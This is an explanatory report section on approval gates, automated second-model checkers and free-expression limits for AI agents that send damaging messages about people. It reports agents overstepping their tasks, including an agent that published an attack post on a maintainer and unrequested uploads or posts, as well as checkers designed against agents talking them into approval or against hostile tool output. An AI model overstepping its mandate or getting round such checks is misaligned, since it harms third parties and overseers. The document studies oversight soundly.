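The fifth premise in the argument for an approval gate is that the gate prevents enough harm to justify its drawbacks. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where AI companies have tested how well people and models catch dangerous commands. Nobody seems to have run the same test on statements about people, so the results are a better guide to how reviewers behave than to how many false accusations they would catch.

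### Kinds of gate

An approval prompt is only one way to check a message before it goes out.

| Gate | What happens to the message | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The agent won't write or send it | Useful warnings don't go out either |
| Draft only | The agent writes it and a person sends it | The person does part of the work every time |
| Approval prompt | The agent waits until a person allows it | Interruptions, and attention that runs out |
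| Delay | The software sends it after a fixed wait unless someone cancels | Urgent messages arrive late |
| Recipient list | The software sends only to approved addresses | Someone has to maintain the list, and new contacts have to wait |
| Volume limit | The software stops after a set number of messages or new recipients | Large but legitimate mailings stall |
| Second model | Another model allows or blocks it | Some computing, and mistakes that nobody may notice |

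Software can easily enforce recipient lists and volume limits because it doesn't have to understand the text. A limit of ten new recipients a day would have prevented most of the AI Village emails, and the organisers' eventual ban on writing to strangers was a kind of recipient list. Neither would stop the email about the applicant's degree if the employer is already an approved contact, because it is a single message.

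Hospitals have the most experience with the draft-only gate. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In live trials, clinicians made fairly little use of the drafts and had to edit nearly all of them before sending. Many felt the drafts lightened their work, but measured time savings were inconsistent. So this gate gets people to read the text, but it removes much of the convenience that makes an agent attractive.

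Commercial agents have mostly relied on asking users for permission and having a second model review actions. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five of these agents in May and June and found that users often had to choose between frequent interruptions and an automatic reviewer they could not inspect or control. They also surveyed 21 research proposals. Over half tried to reduce users' work, often by letting them write rules in ordinary language or by predicting what they would want. None combined low user effort with formally defined rules and predictable enforcement.

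### What people do with approval prompts

Anthropic published the largest test of human reviewers in August 2026 to explain why auto mode was becoming the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, one ordinary approval prompt was replaced with one for a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran even if approved.

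Of the 1,053 testers asked to approve a command, only 143 (13.6%) refused. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused only 6 that the check would have allowed, so adding their refusals would have raised the total blocked to 943, which hardly justifies 1,053 interruptions.

The testers also became less careful over the course of a session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

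Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it benefits from a result that favours the automated check. The testers had no work of their own to lose, and a developer connected to a company's live database might check more carefully than they did. It's also unclear how well the result would apply to messages. Most people can read an email more easily than a command, which should help them check it. But an expert can often tell from a command that it will delete something, whereas a reader can't tell from the sentence "This applicant did not graduate" whether it is false.

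Anthropic's figures from ordinary use also suggest that people approve by habit. Users approve 97% of single permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of those actions are probably harmless, so that alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Although some presumably just want the work done differently, a rejection rate that high means many people read the plan and have an opinion about it.

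Reviewing an agent's plans could help stop harmful messages, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists it as one alternative to a simple choice between approving and rejecting. A plan to research a maintainer's past and publish a post about him, or to email several hundred strangers, is easy to recognise as a bad idea. But a reviewer can't catch a false sentence that the agent hasn't written yet, so the finished text would still need to be checked for damaging claims.

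Even a long record of approvals is weak evidence of how much a user trusts an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, tiredness or the need to keep moving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, users had let actions through without a prompt, some to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Similarly, an approval card that reads "Send email to HR department?" shows the action but not its effect.

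People did better in an experiment closer to everyday life. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action stopped 59.6% of these oversteps and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

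One of the unrequested actions was a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Among participants who reviewed every action, 21% approved it. In a second group, a model reviewed the actions first and referred the doubtful ones to the user. It referred all seven unrequested actions, including the post, which 30% of that group approved. Overall, users in this group approved 46% of the actions that the model had correctly flagged. A second model is therefore of limited use if it only refers suspicious messages to a user who tends to approve them.

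A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data. For sending and publishing, 31 of 35 chose "ask", which left the decision for later, and 48% of those 31 then approved the post. Yan's study can't show why this group was more permissive, and some of its members joined after random assignment had ended. But it suggests that letting people set their own rules won't protect anyone if they usually choose "ask".

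The post was about the user, who could judge whether it was true and whether it was wise. Someone reviewing a claim about a stranger usually knows much less. Of the 34 people who reviewed everything, 30 approved an unnecessary phone call to the airport, the most popular of the seven actions. People seem happy to allow unrequested contact with outsiders if it sounds helpful, so they might also approve an email warning an employer about an applicant.

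### A second model as the checker

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the automated check worked in March 2026. Claude Code could read files, and edit files within a project, without the check. A second model checked most other actions. It first gave a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If the answer was no, it reasoned through the same material and made the final decision.

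On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and both stages together 0.4%. But the full check missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. Anthropic called the check a big improvement on having none, but not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. The August test suggests that careful review is rarer than that comparison implies.

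The second model reads what the user has written and what the agent is asking to do. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't talk the checker into a bad decision, and the results of its searches and other tools, since they may contain hostile instructions. As a result, the checker can't always tell whether the agent found a detail in a search or made it up. Anthropic accepts this for programming, where the missing detail might be the name of a job on a server. But a reviewer of the degree email mainly needs to know whether the agent found or invented the evidence, so a check on claims about people would need to see at least some of the material that Anthropic removes.

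In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent to blog often and not to ask, and a checker might similarly have treated those instructions as permission for the post about Shambaugh.

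OpenAI built a similar system for Codex, its programming agent. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside a restricted area of the computer. The remaining 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. The second model allowed 713 and refused 7. The agent found a safer method for four of those and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

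In tests, the model refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped its task. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the system does not guarantee security. It may also approve a risky action if the user explicitly requested it. That is sensible when the user owns the files at risk, but if the user wants to smear a neighbour, the neighbour is put at risk without having given permission.

Anthropic has strengthened its check since March, partly with help from Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI safety. The check's miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen the mode themselves, so differences between the users or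 their tasks may explain part of the gap.

The check has stopped at least one unwanted publication. Inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to put it on a public code-sharing site instead. The check blocked the upload and prompted the user for instructions. It now also tests whether code is going somewhere public or private before the agent sends it. A similar test would help with private facts about people, which may belong in a personnel file but not on a blog.

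The default rules that Anthropic described in March covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security, acting on things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work, so none of this shows that a second model would catch 89% of false accusations. Operators can add their own rules, including one for damaging claims about named people, but how well it worked would depend on whether the checker had evidence to compare the claims with.

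### Prompts that ask authors to think again

Social platforms began testing pre-posting checks years before AI agents could post. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes a six-week experiment with 219,052 Twitter users. Half of them saw a prompt when they were about to send a reply that an algorithm rated as offensive, and could then edit it, delete it or send it anyway, while the other half saw no prompt.

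People sent 69% of the prompted replies unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. Many revisions were minor, such as replacing letters in a swear word with asterisks. In a sample of revised replies, only 37% were less offensive than the original. Users in the prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the others. Their total number of replies didn't fall, so the prompt doesn't seem to have discouraged ordinary conversation.

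The prompt also had some lasting effect, since fewer of the prompted users went on to write further offensive replies. But it became less effective with repetition. Users cancelled 11% of replies the first time they saw it and a smaller share each time after that, though nobody saw it more than twice a day. An office agent that asks about every email could easily prompt its user that often early in the day.

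Later experiments tested more specific checks. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues, 2024) studied 97,616 users in 33 Reddit communities whose volunteer moderators had written rules for drafts. If a draft broke a rule, the software could explain the problem or block submission until the user fixed it. Users with this feature submitted 13% fewer posts, and Reddit's automatic moderator removed 35% fewer of theirs, yet they had 5.8% more posts still up after three days. Telling people exactly what was wrong stopped some bad posts and turned others into acceptable ones.

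The neighbourhood network Nextdoor tested hiding offensive content without involving the people who wrote it. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, report two trials with 100,000 users each. In the first, the software could hide a comment only after someone had reported it, and views of offensive comments fell by 12%. In the second, it rated posts and comments as soon as people wrote them, and views of offensive posts fell by 95%. The two trials covered different kinds of content, but timing probably explains much of the difference, because people had seen many of the comments in the first trial before anyone reported them.

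Neither filter changed how much offensive content people wrote. Talking to people after they post doesn't seem to help much either. In an experiment reported in *Taming Toxic Talk* (Foote, 2026), chatbots talked with Reddit users who had posted toxic comments. Many took part in good faith and some expressed remorse, but over the next month the users' behaviour did not differ significantly from that of a control group.

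Twitter's prompts were meant for people in a "hot state", who write something in anger and may regret it. A pause gives them time to calm down. They also know what they meant, whether they believe it and how they came to believe it, so a few seconds' thought can be enough to improve the reply.

The person who approves an agent's message usually wrote none of it and isn't angry, so they don't need time to calm down. Waiting also won't tell them whether a claim is true, such as whether a job applicant has a degree. They have a reason to approve the message because they want the agent to finish the task. If they reject an accusation, the agent may write a similar one later unless the operator changes its instructions.

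People who share an article resemble reviewers more closely, because they are passing on someone else's text. After Twitter began asking users who hadn't opened an article whether they wanted to read it before sharing it, the number who opened articles first rose by 33%. Other changes may have contributed, since this figure only compares behavior before and after the prompt was introduced. Still, asking people to look at the source is more useful than asking whether they are sure. An approval prompt could likewise ask the reviewer to open the university's record before the "Send" button becomes available.

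### What a reviewer has to see

Reviewers can only judge what the software shows them. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested this with 80 volunteers who each made 12 decisions about an agent's requests. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user had asked the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent was about to send a file called report.csv. The auditor was an approved recipient and the filename looked ordinary, but the agent had built the file from the full invoices. Only a reviewer who knew the agent's earlier steps could tell.

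Volunteers approved 55% of the forbidden requests when the prompt gave a short description of the action. The rate fell to 43% when the prompt showed the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% when it also included the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. A fourth version contained the same facts as the log, but put the instructions at the top and stated in a sentence or two what the action would do, with links to the supporting steps. Volunteers who saw that version approved 24%.

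Each version had only 20 volunteers, so the difference between the last two may be due to chance. The improvement from the shortest prompt to the fullest is much larger, but with the fullest prompt the typical decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and people approved 86% of the legitimate requests instead of 92%.

The reviewer of a message about a person needs to see its text, recipients, attachments and any quoted messages. The reviewer also needs to see the user's original request, because an accusation that nobody asked for deserves more suspicion than one that answers the employer's question.

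A factual claim needs evidence as well. For the degree email, a useful prompt might read: "The agent searched the university's online register under the applicant's current surname and found no match. It did not search under former surnames. Nobody has asked the applicant." A reviewer could see within seconds that this doesn't prove the applicant lied. The software should take the search terms and results from its own records, because the agent may fail to mention a gap it never noticed.

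*For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, reports that clinicians' checks cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those clinicians generally knew the patient and what had been said, which few people approving an agent's message will. Omissions may be particularly difficult to catch even with that knowledge, because the reader has to notice something that isn't on the page.

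Hossain and colleagues also point out that reviewers could place too much trust in a clear, confident statement of what an action will do, even when it is wrong. They recommend linking every statement to its evidence, which only helps if reviewers open the links. In a simulation covered by *For the record*, clinicians spent an average of four and a half minutes editing each note, far longer than most people spend on an approval prompt.

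The reviewer should be able to change the message as well as stop it. "The applicant invented a degree" could become "We couldn't confirm the degree, so please ask for a certificate." The employer still learns that the degree is unconfirmed, and an honest applicant can clear up the problem. On Twitter, prompts led to revisions more than twice as often as to cancellations, so people seem willing to edit if the software makes it easy.

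### When a gate is worth its cost

The costs and benefits can go into a single rule. A gate is worth having when

p·r·H > c + (1 − p)·f·B

Here p is the chance that a message is harmful, r is the share of harmful messages the gate catches (so the miss rate is 1 − r), and H is the harm one harmful message does. The left side is the average harm the gate prevents per message it covers. On the right, c is the cost of reviewing one message, f is the share of good messages the gate stops, and B is the value of a good message.

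As an invented example, if a harmful message does $5,000 of damage, a review costs $0.50 (a minute of someone's time at $30 an hour), and the gate never stops a good message, the rule simplifies to p > c/(r·H). If the reviewer is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, with r = 0.136, the gate saves more than it costs when more than about 1 message in 1,360 is harmful. Reviewing 1,360 messages costs $680, which equals the expected saving from a 13.6% chance of preventing $5,000 of damage. At r = 0.89, the threshold falls to about 1 in 8,900.

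Experiments give some idea of realistic values for r and f, though none of them tested accusations.

| Who or what checked | What they checked | Bad actions stopped (r) | Good actions stopped (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,053 paid testers | Coding commands, one bad one per session | 13.6% | No figure |
| Claude Code's automated check, August 2026 | The same bad commands | 89% | No figure |
| Claude Code's automated check, March 2026 | Real coding actions | 83% | 0.4% |
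| Codex's automated check, April 2026 | Invented bad actions and real good ones | 90.3% | About 1% |
| 34 people from outside the software industry | Everyday tasks, 7 of 18 actions bad | 59.6% | About 6% |
| 20 volunteers with a short prompt | Office tasks, half of them bad | 45% | 8% |
| 20 volunteers with the fullest prompt | The same kind of tasks | 76% | 14% |

The human results vary enormously, and one likely reason is that bad requests were more common in some tests than in others. People who find a bad request every second or third time have good reason to keep looking. Anthropic's testers saw one among many ordinary prompts, which is closer to real use, so an operator should probably expect a result nearer to theirs. A check also works only if the agent asks for approval. OpenAI's Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have, and any message it failed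 to ask about would lower r further.

Stopping good messages can cost more than the reviewer's time. Suppose a good message is worth $10 and time again costs $30 an hour. With the short prompt that Hossain and colleagues tested, the gate breaks even when about 1 message in 2,300 is harmful. With the fullest prompt, the threshold is about 1 in 2,200. The fullest prompt catches many more harmful messages, but it also takes longer and stops more good ones, so the two thresholds are almost the same. A threshold shows when a gate is better than none, but choosing between two gates requires comparing their gains. If 1 message in 1,000 is harmful, the fullest prompt gains about $2.10 per message and the short one about $1.30.

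Nobody knows p, the rate at which agents' messages cause harm, but for damaging claims about named people it is probably well above these thresholds. The agent that Lermen and colleagues used to unmask forum users was wrong about one in ten of the people it named. If one in ten mistaken accusations did $5,000 of damage, an agent with that error rate would cause harm with about 1 accusation in 100. Even an inattentive reviewer would then be worth paying $0.50 per message, although about 86 of every 100 harmful accusations would still go out.

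Reviewing a thank-you note to a colleague usually costs more than it saves. If the worst plausible outcome is $1 worth of annoyance, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of problems saves at most about 14 cents per note, even if every note is annoying, and the review costs more than that.

The rule treats r as fixed, but r falls as reviewers see more prompts. Each prompt about a harmless thank-you note makes a reviewer slightly more likely to approve the degree email. Early in a session, r was 17% for Anthropic's testers, which puts the threshold in the first example at 1 in 1,700. After 50 prompts, r was 5%, which puts it at 1 in 500. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats reviewers' attention as limited and argues that requiring approval too often can do worse than requiring it only a few times. Its results come from a model of tired reviewers, not from experiments on people, but they are consistent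 with the decline among Anthropic's testers.

Suppose an office agent sends 1,000 messages a week and 20 of them make damaging claims about people. Reviewing all 1,000 at $0.50 each costs $500. Reviewing only the 20 costs $10 and gives the reviewer time to study each one. A second model could pick out the 20. Each extra message it flagged would add only $0.50, but any harmful message it missed would be sent without review.

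A slower check by someone who knows the facts may also be better value than a quick glance. The clinicians in *For the record* removed about seven-eighths of the serious errors. If a reviewer could do that well in four and a half minutes, at $30 an hour, each review would cost $2.25 and checking would pay for itself if at least 1 message in about 1,950 were harmful. The inattentive reviewer's checks cost less than a quarter as much each, but they pay for themselves only if at least 1 message in 1,360 is harmful.

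Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, used a related calculation to decide when an agent should pause during a long task. In a test with 48 people, occasional checks during the task cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. Their model counts only the user's time, because the user can correct a mistake and have the agent redo the work. If applied to messages, it would leave out most of H, which falls on someone other than the user.

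An operator may also leave out most of H, because the damage from a false accusation falls mainly on the person accused, while the operator pays for the reviews and loses the value of any good messages that don't go out. If the operator expects to pay only $100 of the $5,000, the inattentive reviewer seems worthwhile to them only when more than 1 message in 27 is harmful. The operator would then reject a check that is well worth having when the accused person's losses are counted in full.

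## Who should do the checking, and the objection from free expression

An operator who expects to pay for only a small part of the damage will tend to check too little, so it may be better for someone else to do the checking. The main alternatives are the company that makes the model or product and the platform that receives the message. Moving the check also changes who can delay someone else's speech, which affects how serious the objection from free expression is.

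### The product, the operator and the platform

A developer can reach the most agents at once. If it builds a check into its product, millions of users get it without doing anything, and it can cover both the user's request and the finished text. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a product that combines a built-in check with the user's own settings. Dots are agents that run all the time, each on its own computer. Users define what a dot may do alone, partly through "Custom Rules", and a separate check runs before it acts.

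Operators know things that developers don't, such as whether their firm is in a dispute with a particular contractor. A charity could require approval for any message that mentions one of its clients. But this only works if the operator wants a check, and the operator in the matplotlib case had told the agent to stop asking.

Free software weakens both kinds of check. Shambaugh points out that agents like MJ Rathbun use a mix of commercial and open models, through software already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers. Anyone running this software can delete its approval step. If a commercial model refuses to write an accusation, the operator can try another company's model, or download an open one and retrain it not to refuse. Regulators face a similar difficulty. According to HIIG, the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to assess and reduce systemic risks,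 but several parties may share responsibility for a customised OpenClaw agent.

An approval prompt that is on by default can still prevent accidents, since operators who mean no harm may leave it on.

A platform's check works whatever software the sender uses. The post attacking Shambaugh was on a github.io address, so GitHub, which also hosts matplotlib's discussions, could have taken it down. A platform can see the text, the age of the account, how fast it posts and how many people have complained. But it doesn't know what the operator told the agent, whether anyone read the post before it was published, or what evidence the agent had. It also has no control over a blog on the operator's own server.

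Private email has no platform in this sense, only a mail system that filters out spam and viruses. In the US, the Fair Credit Reporting Act does provide one safeguard at the receiving end. An employer that plans to reject an applicant because of a screening company's background report must first give the applicant a copy. The Act wouldn't cover an email from a stranger's agent about an invented degree, but the employer could still show the applicant the email and ask for a certificate. This is probably the most reliable check on that email, because the applicant knows the truth.

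### Existing rules for statements about people

In May 2005 an anonymous contributor wrote a Wikipedia biography that falsely linked John Seigenthaler, a retired newspaper editor, to two assassinations. It stayed up for about four months, and other websites copied it. After Seigenthaler wrote about it in USA Today, Wikipedia stopped unregistered visitors from creating articles, and by the end of the year its editors had written a policy on biographies of living persons.

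Under that policy, editors must immediately remove any contentious claim about a living person that has no source or a poor one, without waiting to discuss it. Anyone who wants to keep the claim has to justify it. This checking mostly happens after publication because edits normally appear at once, although on some protected articles an experienced editor has to accept a newcomer's edit first. Wikipedia is stricter about bots, and an operator needs approval for a bot's task before running it.

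The biography policy would suit agents well because a reviewer only has to check whether a good source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. The degree email would fail this test if the agent's only evidence was a search that found nothing.

Before a newsroom publishes a risky story, a lawyer asks what evidence supports each damaging claim, and reporters ask the person concerned for a response. Ofcom, which regulates British broadcasting, normally requires broadcasters to give people accused of wrongdoing a timely chance to reply. An agent could do the same with almost no effort. If it emailed the applicant, it might learn that the university had listed the degree under a former surname.

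A law requiring everyone to do this could restrict free expression. In *Mosley v. United Kingdom* (2011), Max Mosley, whose private life a newspaper had exposed, argued that the law should require newspapers to warn people before publishing private facts about them. The European Court of Human Rights rejected his argument. It thought such a duty might discourage serious journalism, and doubted it would work, since any version would need an exception for stories in the public interest.

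Social platforms ban harassment and doxxing, but they mostly enforce these rules after someone reports a post or software detects it. Their rules on automated accounts apply earlier. GitHub, for example, doesn't let bots register accounts, but a person can set up a "machine account" and take responsibility for what it does. So in principle someone was answerable to GitHub for MJ Rathbun's actions, though the rule didn't identify that person to Shambaugh.

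The EU's Digital Services Act requires websites that host other people's content to let anyone report material they consider illegal. The person reporting must explain the problem and give its exact location, usually a web address. The host must then make a timely and careful decision and give the author reasons if it restricts the post. The Act also forbids governments from making hosts monitor everything they store. HIIG argues that European regulation has yet to deal with harm that builds up across time and platforms. Reporting one web address at a time doesn't suit that kind of harm, and it doesn't help the applicant, who has never seen the email.

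matplotlib's rule that a person must answer for each contribution applies before the contribution goes in. But it doesn't cover what an agent writes elsewhere, and the attack followed a routine use of the rule.

| Rule | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's policies | Approval of bots, review of edits to some articles | Immediate removal of poorly sourced claims |
| Newsroom practice | Legal review, request for a response | Correction or retraction |
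| Platform rules on harassment and doxxing | Some automatic filtering | Removal of posts, suspension of accounts |
| Platform rules on automated accounts | Conditions for having an account | Suspension |
| Digital Services Act | No check of individual posts | Report, decision and reasons |
| matplotlib's rule | A responsible person for each contribution | No effect on posts elsewhere |

Newsrooms can check everything in advance because they publish relatively little, and they have reason to because they can be sued for it. Platforms accept text from millions of people, so they mostly wait for complaints. A single operator with an agent can now publish more than a newsroom does, without employing an editor or a lawyer.

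### What developers tell their models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have each published a document on how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives "sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" as an example of a mistake models might make. It says that sending an email may be hard or impossible to reverse, and tells models to prefer methods that cause little disruption to users and non-users. If a user has a problem with a colleague or other peer, the model may give advice but must never message that person on its own initiative. The model also must not act as an enforcer of laws or morality, which would rule out MJ Rathbun's campaign against supposed prejudice.

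The 2025 Spec also requires the model and user to agree on what the model may do alone and when it must stop for approval. In it, OpenAI warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions could get them into the habit of confirming everything.

That version of the Spec dates from October 2025, and OpenAI published a reorganised one on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new version is organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, notes that the rule about side effects has moved from "root" level, where nobody could override it, to "user" level, where a user can. He regrets the change, but also cites an assessment by the AI model Opus that it makes no practical difference.

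The change could matter to the person a message is about. Users can reasonably accept a risk to their own files, but the old rule also covered disruption to non-users, who haven't agreed to any risk. But OpenAI's account of what root-level rules are for now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information. A user should therefore meet more resistance when asking an agent to publish a neighbour's medical records than when asking it to accuse the neighbour of theft.

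Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, describes an example about private information that is also in the new version. A user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about a change of restaurant, and ChatGPT must leave out a pregnancy that the user mentioned in another conversation. A human reviewer might miss this kind of leak, because the sentence about the pregnancy would be true and polite. Mowshowitz quotes another passage, about a user who might later regret an angry email. The model can raise this possibility, but the decision is still the user's.

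Cornelißen (2026) points out in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI admits its current models don't fully meet these aims.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to be helpful while avoiding actions that are "unsafe, unethical, or deceptive", like a conscientious professional who wouldn't harm or deceive third parties for a client. Anthropic advises special caution about destructive actions and thinks a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before one. For now, it also wants Claude to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, because Claude's judgement isn't good enough and mistakes could be serious. This is close to the argument for requiring approval before agents send messages about real people, since such a report accuses someone.

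Microsoft's 37-page draft code is meant to guide its models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026), and the company is asking for feedback on it (Woollacott, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, 2026). The draft requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, September 2026). An agent that followed it couldn't respond to a blocked email by posting the same text on a website. That would make an approval requirement harder to evade, but someone would still have to decide which messages need approval.

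An article in Lawfare objects that Anthropic borrows the authority of public law by calling a corporate product a "constitution". The other two documents are corporate products too. The companies can rewrite all three whenever they like, and a delivery driver whom an agent accuses of theft has no vote on them and probably couldn't enforce them in court.

### Prior restraint

Prior restraint means stopping speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. English printers needed a licence until 1695. The jurist William Blackstone later defined the freedom of the press as "laying no previous restraints upon publications", which meant that people could publish what they liked but had to answer for it.

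The U.S. Supreme Court relied on this idea in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Minnesota allowed judges to shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance, and a judge had shut down a crudely antisemitic Minneapolis paper that accused local officials of tolerating gangsters. By five votes to four, the Court struck down the law as it applied to the paper. The officials could sue for libel, but the state couldn't silence the publisher in advance, except in rare cases such as preventing the publication of troop movements in wartime.

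The First Amendment restricts the government, not a company that makes its own product pause before sending an email or an operator who wants to read what an agent publishes in the operator's name. An approval gate does resemble government censorship in that it stops text before publication. But newspapers have always decided what not to print, and people don't usually call an editor a censor for cutting an unsupported accusation.

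If a few companies make most of the agents people use, a shared default rule against accusing anyone could still silence more people than the Minnesota judge did. OpenAI seems aware of this, because its 2025 Spec warns models against avoiding topics in a way that, at scale, might "shut out some viewpoints from public life". An approval step the user controls is much less worrying than a refusal, since the user can read the accusation and send it anyway.

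A law requiring approval would raise harder questions. No official would read the messages, so it wouldn't be the kind of licensing system Blackstone had in mind. But a law that covered only accusations would single out speech by its content, and American courts uphold most such laws only if they serve a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary. The European Convention on Human Rights gives governments more room because it expressly allows restrictions necessary to protect people's reputations.

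### Complaints, reviews and whistleblowing

People have good reasons to send damaging messages about others. A tenant may want an agent to report a landlord for ignoring a gas leak, or a patient may want to warn others about a careless dentist. If the approval step is annoying enough, some of these people will give up, probably starting with those who have the least time.

In most of these cases, though, the person who asked for the message is also the best person to approve it. The tenant smelled the gas, so they can tell at once whether the agent described it correctly. Reading the complaint before it goes out also protects the tenant, because an invented detail could give the landlord an excuse to dismiss the rest. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, by contrast, an agent spread an accusation because someone posing as its owner told it to.

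For whistleblowers, it matters a great deal who approves the message. Suppose a nurse uses the hospital's agent to report unsafe staffing to a regulator, and the hospital's settings send every accusation to a manager for approval. This would be worse than having no approval step, because the manager would learn of the report before the regulator did and might learn who wrote it. The approval prompt should go to the nurse, and the hospital shouldn't be able to read or block the message. A developer could build this in for reports to regulators, although a nurse worried about surveillance would be wiser to use a personal device.

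Journalists who use agents for research would notice little difference if approval were required, since an editor should read the story anyway. They could lose sources if an approval log recorded the sources' names, so the software should store only the information needed for approval.

### Criticism of powerful people

Powerful people often complain that reports about them are unfair, and an approval requirement might give them a new way to pressure critics. A minister could lobby an AI company to treat every claim about ministers as high-risk. Users would then get a warning whenever they criticised the government but not when they praised it.

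The main protection for free expression is that the person a message is about doesn't get to decide whether it goes out. A newsroom asks a politician for a response but doesn't need the politician's permission to publish, and an approval rule can work the same way. The rule can also be looser for messages about official conduct, so that an opinion about how a councillor voted wouldn't need approval.

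A uniform approval requirement would still favour organisations over individuals. A large company can pay someone to approve its agent's messages all day, while a volunteer who monitors the council in the evenings has to do it alone. This is a reason to keep approval requests few.

### People who rely on assistants to communicate

Some people can't easily write or send a message without help. Pressing an extra button can take real effort for someone who controls a computer with eye movements, and a person with dyslexia may use an assistant to avoid rereading text. If approval takes them longer than it takes most people, requiring it limits their speech more.

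Confirmation can also help disabled users. The main international standard for accessible websites requires sites to let people reverse, check or confirm certain legal and financial submissions, because a slip of the hand or a misread word can have serious consequences. Sending a false accusation by mistake seems similarly serious.

The burden of approving messages depends mostly on the design. A user could listen to the message and approve it by voice. If the user dictated the exact words, the software could count that as approval. It would need to ask mainly when the agent has added a claim the user didn't make, and it could read out only that claim.

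### Whether liability afterwards is enough

Blackstone's view, that people should publish freely and answer for it later, implies that agents don't need approval before publishing. An operator who expects to pay damages for false accusations will want to prevent them, and knows better than any developer which messages are risky. Relying on liability works fairly well for a large company with a known address and money in the bank.

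Suing afterward works badly for the cases that make agents worrying. Shambaugh couldn't sue an operator he couldn't identify, and the applicant can't sue over an email nobody has told them about. Many people also can't afford a lawsuit. The judges in *Near* could point to libel suits as the officials' remedy partly because everyone knew who published the newspaper.

Liability can also discourage more speech than an approval check does. An operator who fears a ruinous lawsuit may bar the agent from writing about anyone, which would stop the tenant's complaint along with the false ones. A quick check of the evidence would still allow the complaint. Liability and checking work better together, since liability gives operators a reason to take the check seriously.

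One way to make liability more effective is to require every agent that contacts strangers to have a responsible person, as matplotlib does for code. Publishing that person's name would endanger some critics who have good reason to be anonymous, and the U.S. Supreme Court has protected anonymous political leaflets. A platform could instead keep the name private unless a court ordered it to disclose it.

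### Whether AI output is protected speech

If AI output isn't speech in the constitutional sense, governments can regulate it much more freely, including by requiring approval. In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that it isn't, because nobody is using the output to communicate a message of their own. A model's developer doesn't know or intend what it will write in a particular conversation.

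In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson take the other side, relying partly on the rights of people who read AI output and use it to create their own speech. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) supports them. In that case, the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law that required the post office to hold foreign communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The law was a kind of approval requirement, and although addressees only had to return a card, the Court struck it down because it burdened their right to receive the material. The decision didn't rest on the foreign senders' rights.

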